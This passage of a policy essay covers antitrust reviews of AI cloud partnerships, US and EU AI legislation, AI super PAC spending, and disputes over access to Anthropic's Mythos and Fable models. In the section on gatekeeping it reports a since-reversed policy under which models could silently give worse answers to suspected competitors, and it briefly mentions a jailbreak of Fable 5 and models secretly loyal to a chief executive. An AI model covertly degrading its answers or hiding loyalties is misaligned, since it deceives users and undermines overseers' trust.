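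The arrangement suits the developer too, since it needs money and computing capacity, but the terms could harm competition. *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) reports that FTC staff found the partnerships gave the cloud companies consultation rights, some control, and some exclusivity, to varying degrees. According to the staff report, cloud companies can also get sensitive technical and business information that others may not have. Google could, for example, learn what kind of computing capacity Anthropic expects to need for its next model while planning the next Gemini. Other developers might also find it harder to get computing capacity and engineers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025).

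The FTC used a power to demand information from companies without accusing them of anything, so the report did not decide whether the partnerships were legal. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a statement that such deals could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the report only in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Three days later, President Trump made him chairman. The timing suggests that any loss of momentum had at least as much to do with the change of government as with competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

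The partnerships may also have increased competition among AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily have challenged Google without a cloud company's money. Each now rents computing power from several suppliers, so it relies less on any one of them. Blocking the deals in 2019 or 2023 might have protected competition between cloud companies but left Google with fewer rivals in AI.

### How the UK authority ruled

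Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if one business gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, which doesn't require a majority of the shares. The target must also have enough British sales, or the two businesses must together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in Britain. The CMA considers whether a deal would substantially reduce competition only after the deal passes these tests.

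| Deal | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but allowed | Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology, but Inflection was too weak a rival for this to reduce competition much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside merger law | Anthropic had less than £70 million of British sales, and the companies' combined share was below a quarter |
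| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside merger law | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside merger law | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 and had not moved up to actual control |

Only the Inflection decision judged the effect on competition. The CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, said that the OpenAI decision should not be taken as a clean bill of health for the partnership. Microsoft's influence was already strong enough to count under merger law in 2019, but the CMA did not begin looking until December 2023, far too late to review that change. Because merger law examines changes in control, a company that gains influence early, while its partner is small and obscure, may never face a review, however important the partner becomes.

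The CMA based its three decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic on these rules, and it did not say that a race between AI companies made review unnecessary. Politics may have influenced the last decision. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. But the CMA had already decided the Amazon and Google cases by then. The European Commission had similarly found in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

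European and British regulators have done more with newer laws that apply to Google because of its size and do not require a merger or a past offence. These laws still concern access to markets. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google's search business a special status that allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on it. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries. Mehta had refused a similar request because it had nothing to do with the illegal contracts. That same month, the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, including whether chatbot companies should receive it.

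### What competition law cannot reach

A frontier developer could gain enormous power without breaking competition law. Suppose its researchers discover a method that puts its models two years ahead of everyone else's. That lead would be legal, even if it made the developer a monopoly. The Sherman Act would apply only if the developer then used illegal means to keep rivals out.

Antitrust law is also hard to apply to a model that a company never sells. Antitrust cases usually begin by defining a market, and a system that a developer uses only internally has no customers. American courts also seldom force a company to supply its competitors. In the search case, Mehta ruled that Google had no duty to give Microsoft equal treatment in an advertising tool, and he later ordered data sharing only as a remedy for conduct he had already found illegal. Cotra's proposal to make AI companies sell the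 models they use internally would therefore almost certainly need a new law.

Antitrust law is even less able to limit political influence. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies do not violate the Sherman Act by lobbying together for laws that hurt their competitors. If OpenAI and Google jointly persuaded Congress to pass safety rules that only they could afford to follow, smaller developers would have no antitrust claim over the lobbying itself.

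Modern courts hearing antitrust cases mostly ask about prices, quality and innovation. Congress had wider aims when it passed the Sherman Act. Senator John Sherman compared the great trusts of his day to kings, and some of today's enforcers want courts to take political power seriously again. Political power is harder to measure than prices, quality or innovation, and a judge who tried to decide how much of it a company should have would also need a standard for "too much", which the statute doesn't provide.

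Competition law still helps indirectly. It could stop Google from buying Anthropic, and it makes a government unhappy with one AI supplier more likely to find another. But more competition can speed up the race, and rules against agreements between competitors can hinder developers who want to slow down together.

The slow pace of litigation may be the most serious practical limit on antitrust enforcement. More than five years passed between the government's complaint against Google and the final judgment, and the appeals will add to that. Anthropic did not exist when the case began and was worth more than $1 trillion before it ended. If a developer used a lead of a few months to gain power over others, it would have done so long before a court defined the relevant market.

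## AI laws under competitive pressure in the United States and the European Union

A legislature can bind every AI developer at once, unlike voluntary safety policies, and it can set limits before any developer has broken the law, which a judge in an antitrust case cannot do. Several of the largest developers and their investors fought the American bills, even though a developer that worries mainly about its rivals should welcome a law that covers them all. In public, they cited China and conflicting state rules much more than competition with each other.

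### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a mass-casualty attack. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, and it planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

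OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in California. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and said that Washington should make the rules. Andreessen Horowitz warned about China on its website. Wiener meant the bill to cover any developer that did business in California, so a company could not have escaped it by moving to Texas, which weakens the argument about leaving. Meta gave away the weights of its models and feared liability for what strangers did with them, so a law that treated all developers alike on paper could still hurt Meta more than its competitors.

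Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them, including a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei says he still has mixed feelings about the bill. He thinks that rules written before the dangers are clear can create pointless work and miss the most important risks.

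Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also stressed innovation and the number of leading AI companies in the state. None of these reasons depends on a race between the companies, since a governor would want to protect a large local industry even if it were a monopoly. The veto is therefore weak evidence for the decision version of crowding out.

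### What California and New York passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report such risks. It does not require audits or a way to shut models down, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

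Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had made similar commitments to the federal government or the European Union as already complying, and compared state rules to obstacles in the space race. Competition between developers was fiercer in 2025 than in 2024, but California still passed SB 53, without the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost developers most. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that begin to restore some of what was left out, by setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

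New York's RAISE Act also got weaker before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban, cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million, and brought the text close to that of California's law. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect in January 2027. Technology companies and investors had lobbied hard for the changes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), they usually complain that a growing patchwork of state rules could stop them from developing AI quickly.

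The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit, since a company that must satisfy fifty regulators will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. But this is only a reason for states to have matching rules, and New York could have matched California by persuading California to adopt the ban.

### Washington against the states

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters said that state regulation would help China overtake the United States. OpenAI, Meta and Google, which compete for the same customers, had all pressed the federal government for national rules that would limit state regulation, as had the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. More than 100 non-profit organisations, officials and policy experts opposed the ban, as did Dario Amodei,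 Anthropic's chief executive. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump tried again to block state AI laws, this time without Congress. His executive order tells federal agencies to challenge the laws in court and to withhold certain funds from states that keep them. It makes exceptions for laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. The order says that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It therefore presents regulation as an obstacle to winning, which is one way the race can crowd out governance. However, a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

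Members of Congress then began to offer new requirements for AI companies in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group quoted by Roll Call said the draft did too little about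 the dangers of advanced AI.

A Senate draft in September went further by proposing to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though it would still override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month, a week before senators went home to campaign, only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

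Apart from the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September, the main federal step of 2026 was another executive order. Under it, developers have been able to voluntarily submit new models to the government since June. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which ones count as frontier models, and the government can have exclusive access to those for up to thirty days before their wider release.

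In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws without adding federal safeguards in return, but by September 2026 senators were discussing a power to stop AI releases. The drafts became stronger while the commercial race intensified, which we would not expect if the race were steadily crowding out safeguards. Congress's failure to pass them has simpler explanations, including a dispute over whether federal law should preempt state law, which divides people who agree on testing.

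### Who pays for the campaigns

Companies that lobby the federal government must report what they spend. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, though that includes lobbying on many issues besides AI.

Far more money goes into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Its main committee received $50.3 million between August and December 2025 and another $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* filings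 (2026) for those periods.

Four people had given the main committee $75 million by March 2026, more than 99% of what it had raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The larger total of over $140 million that the network announced in April includes affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Adding up every committee's receipts would count some dollars twice, because money also moves within the network. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in the second quarter the main committee passed $10 million each to the affiliates Think Big and American Mission and kept $31.5 million.

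The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has close ties to Anthropic. Its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists $3.41 million in receipts for the second quarter. Amodei and five other Anthropic employees gave more than 92% of the total, including $1 million from Amodei. An engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000, so a few donors support the side that their employer's president or investors oppose.

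Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a related non-profit, Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a group that has $20 million from one donor for policy advertisements can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

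By late June, committees that favour lighter AI rules had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections, and committees that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million (Fortune, 2026). The money also reached state elections (Chenoweth, 2026). State legislators write the AI laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override.

Molly White, a researcher who tracks this spending, told WYSU that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If so, commercial rivalry has helped to keep AI regulation a political issue, because each company's allies spend money to argue against the other's. But the two networks campaign on testing and state laws, not on whether OpenAI or Anthropic has too much power.

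### What the money bought in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, went through the competitive races on the day after the general election. The clearest contests were these:

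| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham by Stan's count, $4.1 million by White's | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
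| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future did badly in close races, and Public First had mixed results. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", might have lost even without any AI money. A Republican whom Public First supported in Alabama lost on the same night, and that defeat doesn't show that voters dislike AI safety.

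By late October, the networks had also put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, Sledge found from federal records and independent race ratings. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Spending on a safe seat cannot change who wins, but it can earn a future lawmaker's gratitude, so a count of wins and losses may understate what the donors got.

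The primary in New York shows how hard it is to judge such spending. The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act remained law. The donors wasted more than $8 million if they wanted a friendlier member of Congress, but they may have succeeded if they wanted to discourage other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills. That effect would be hard to measure because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign.

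Voters could not always see who funded the campaign spending. One affiliate, Building the Future, had reported raising nothing by the end of September and then spent $2.51 million to support Graham, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

### Europe's law and its delays

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it, give the businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect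 the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or have a model withdrawn from the market.

Competition between companies affected the European debate more openly than the American one. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to catch up with OpenAI. The governments were trying to weaken a safeguard because of a commercial race, as the decision version predicts, but they also hoped to make the field less concentrated. The rules survived in a lighter form. Two months after negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was already OpenAI's largest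 investor.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the competitiveness argument in a 2024 report for the Commission. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because of heavy regulation. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that simplifies several technology laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the part about AI in May 2026.

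The agreement postpones the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products such as lifts or toys are delayed until August 2028. The Commission justified the delays partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The delays mostly help banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their existing duties for their general-purpose models, and the package gives the Commission's AI Office more authority over companies that build products on their own models. The competitiveness argument therefore weakened European protections against unfair treatment by AI systems much more than it weakened oversight of the companies that train the models.

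### How much of this concerns power

Most of these provisions deal with what a model might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Three kinds could also limit how a company can use its model: public computing capacity, whistleblower protections, and disclosure of how a developer uses its models internally.

| Law | Main duties on dangerous capabilities | Public compute | Whistleblowers | Internal use |
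|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan, shutdown, yearly audit, reasonable care | Planned | Protected | Duties began before any use beyond training and testing |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports | Planned | Protected | Risk summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports | None | No protection of its own | Safety framework must cover it |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Separate EU programme | Protected under general EU law | Largely exempt |

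California's laws do best by this measure, but their effect is still modest. SB 53 requires a plan for CalCompute but leaves its funding to a later budget. If the state bought 10,000 advanced chips, university researchers could do a great deal with them, including checking some of the developers' claims, but they would have only about 0.6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

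The whistleblower protection is stronger because it covers the people most likely to discover a secret. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage of over $1 billion. An engineer who found managers training a model to obey the chief executive above the law would therefore have to argue that this could lead to such a catastrophe, or rely on ordinary employment law.

Disclosure of internal use bears most directly on the danger Cotra describes, that a company keeps its best model to itself. California officials get a summary of the risks the developer sees in its own use of the model, but they do not learn how far ahead the model is or who may give it instructions, and nobody outside the company gets to use it. In Europe, the law mostly does not cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes.

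One provision of the AI Act comes closer to the critics' concern by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk partly because of its reach. The Commission presumes wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the classification only brings the same duties to test and report. The code of practice developers can follow to meet those duties names four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could cover a developer that used its chatbot to sway voters. No law in the table limits how much compute a company may control, requires it to sell its best model, or regulates whom the model obeys.

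### Anthropic's June 2026 proposal

Amodei published his essay together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Until then the company had mainly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety work, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei argues that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview shows that the risks are real and that disclosure is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot fly passengers until a regulator has approved them.

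Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a federal agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report incidents promptly. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for the four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic has its own reason to want those safeguards after its dispute with the Pentagon, but anyone who fears that a president would reward friendly AI companies also has reason to want them.

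Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei discusses concentrated power and proposes several restraints on the state. He wants court and legislative oversight of autonomous weapons, a ban on their domestic use, and limits on the government's purchase of Americans' personal data. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's own. He does not propose the same right for a customer or a town in a dispute with an AI company.

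He also accepts that companies are a danger, citing the East India Company, and writes that AI may soon be too powerful to "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". For companies, he proposes the testing regime and more internal separation of powers, with Anthropic's trust as an example. The testing would help only indirectly, because a model that obeyed its developer's chief executive perfectly could pass tests for all four dangers unless the examiners treated secret loyalty as a loss of control.

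### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of Anthropic's policies were attributing them to self-interest well before June. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally works this way, because an industry cares far more about its own rules than the average voter does.

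If the required tests cost $20 million per model, to use an invented figure, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its autumn 2026 rate, but 20% for a developer with sales of $100 million. A cautious regulator would also be slowest to approve open-weight models, because the government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. If testing added a year to the four-month lag of open-weight models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would lose the competitors that do most to limit their prices.

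Defenders of the proposal can reply that the threshold exempts small developers, and that the first company to encounter a new danger will usually be the one with the most capable model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could stop its own most profitable releases. This reply is good but incomplete, because a threshold fixed in computing operations covers more companies as chips improve. If the cost of compute halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, so whether the threshold protects newcomers depends on who updates it.

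Anthropic's changing position is consistent with both self-interest and conviction. In 2024 it asked California to limit the state's power to enforce rules before harm had occurred. In 2026, as a far larger company, it asked for the federal government to have the power to block models in advance. Critics can say that it began to favor strict rules once it could afford them, while Amodei can say that the evidence of danger arrived in between, which is also true. People can also support the same law for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Anthropic's leaders could have both motives, and the rule might still be a good one.

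The details Anthropic fights for while lawmakers write the text would be better evidence of its motives. Government-funded tests for small developers would remove Anthropic's advantage without making anyone less safe. If it supported them, the capture theory would be much weaker, and if it lobbied against them, it would be hard to believe the company is sincere. Its position on rules that burden only the leading company would be informative for the same reason. One such rule would require models to be tested before the company uses them for its own research. Its support for SB 53 counts slightly in its favour here, but writing a summary for California officials takes little effort.

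Once such a law was in force, outsiders could compare how long equally risky models from large and small developers waited for approval, and count how many testers later took jobs with the companies they had tested. They could also see how Anthropic responded the first time a regulator blocked a version of Claude.

Leading the Future deserves the same scrutiny, because a weak national rule that cancels stronger state rules can also serve the regulated firms. Its donors say they want one set of rules instead of fifty. The Senate's September draft would give them that, along with a regulator that could stop a release. If they want uniformity, they have good reason to support the draft.

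## Disputes over access to Anthropic's models in 2026

Congress had not settled who may use a frontier model or for what purpose, so Anthropic and the US government disputed these questions case by case in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld its best model from the public and chose who could use it. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had tried to make the company drop two limits on military use of Claude.

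### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know of, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

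Anthropic picked these examples itself. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and how the company tested them. The card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Most readers could therefore study Anthropic's claims in detail but could not check them.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave members of a programme called Project Glasswing access to the model. Its eleven named partners at launch were the technology giants Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia; the chip company Broadcom; the network company Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated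 $4 million to open-source security groups.

It made sense to start with these organisations because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals outside Project Glasswing. But two of the partners, Amazon and Google, also own part of Anthropic and sell it compute. All eleven partners are headquartered in the United States, and they did not include OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

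In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had little representation from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

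Anthropic applied the criteria itself, and its announcement mentions no appeal for organisations it turned down, though a public agency might well have chosen the same criteria. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need tools this powerful. The programme's roughly 200 members would have made up 0.2% of even 100,000. The programme came close to what Marciniak fears from private governance, because the service mattered a great deal and rejected applicants probably had no alternative.

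In October Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply for access, but Anthropic still decides who gets it.

### Safety as a reason for gatekeeping

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski argues that a handful of private companies increasingly decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. As an example of gatekeeping, he cites an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

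Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could find and correct mistakes, but researchers outside the AI companies cannot do this without being able to examine the systems. He wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money and with its own large supply of compute, where scientists from many institutions could work on frontier AI. He admits its budget could not match those of the largest companies.

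Mythos Preview is a harder case for this argument than the one Konwinski picked. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in hampering competitors, but it gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview. Open discussion also works differently when the mistake is a software flaw. Even strong believers in open-source software often report a flaw privately and publish it only after it is fixed, because publication helps attackers immediately but helps defenders only once they have installed the fix. Anthropic followed this custom, and for many unrepaired flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw in the meantime.

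Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic, in a draft announcement that leaked early, warned of coming models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The programme's first two months support the warning. By early June the original 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, about 200 each, and Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while the software's owners were still fixing them.

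Anthropic was probably right to restrict the model, but Konwinski is also right that a company should not make such a decision alone. Anthropic partly agrees with him, and said in its April announcement that an independent body of public and private organisations might be the ideal place for this work in the medium term. Konwinski's commons would face the same choice if it built a model this good at hacking, but it would be accountable to more people.

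### How long Anthropic had this ability to itself

Anthropic was the first company to widen access to models in the class of Mythos Preview, though rivals should have ended its advantage quickly if competition disperses power. In June it expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. TelecomLive's *As US bans Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as a special version of Mythos for a wider audience. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which gave it more information about what they were doing.

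The timing is puzzling because only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release such abilities safely. Perhaps it decided that Fable's imperfect safeguards were good enough. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since Anthropic had just filed to go public and could earn little from a model it hardly sold. But Anthropic did not cite a rival's release as the reason in its statements of 2 and 12 June, so the case offers little support for the decision version of crowding out.

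OpenAI may have caught up faster than Anthropic forecast. About five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. This suggests that Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model this dangerous, although the rating is not a direct comparison with Mythos Preview.

A US government centre for testing AI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*. If the same lags applied to hacking, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in June by DeepSeek's estimate and in December by the US centre's.

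Rivals therefore probably limited how long Anthropic could have kept this ability to itself, but they did not end the exclusive period. When a careless competitor releases an equivalent model, Anthropic can no longer choose who gets to defend themselves first, but the defenders also lose their head start, which they would never have had under Cotra's proposal on selling internal models.

### The government's order on Fable 5

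On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

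The government's letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed the order was about a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. In this case, somebody had asked Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without one.

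This is only Anthropic's account. If it is accurate, the order removed one company's product but left customers free to buy the same ability from a competitor. That would have made nobody safer and given OpenAI an unearned commercial advantage. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. By October it was offering its newer Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams.

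Foreign customers learned that their access depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic. A European power company that wants to repair its software has no vote in American elections or seat on Anthropic's board. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. In an article for the Politeia Research Foundation, summarised by the Free Press Journal, Emanuele Rossi argues that America's allies now have to ask how predictable their access to such technology will be.

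### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI can choose and attack targets by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down, largely from undisputed facts.

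In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. The Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

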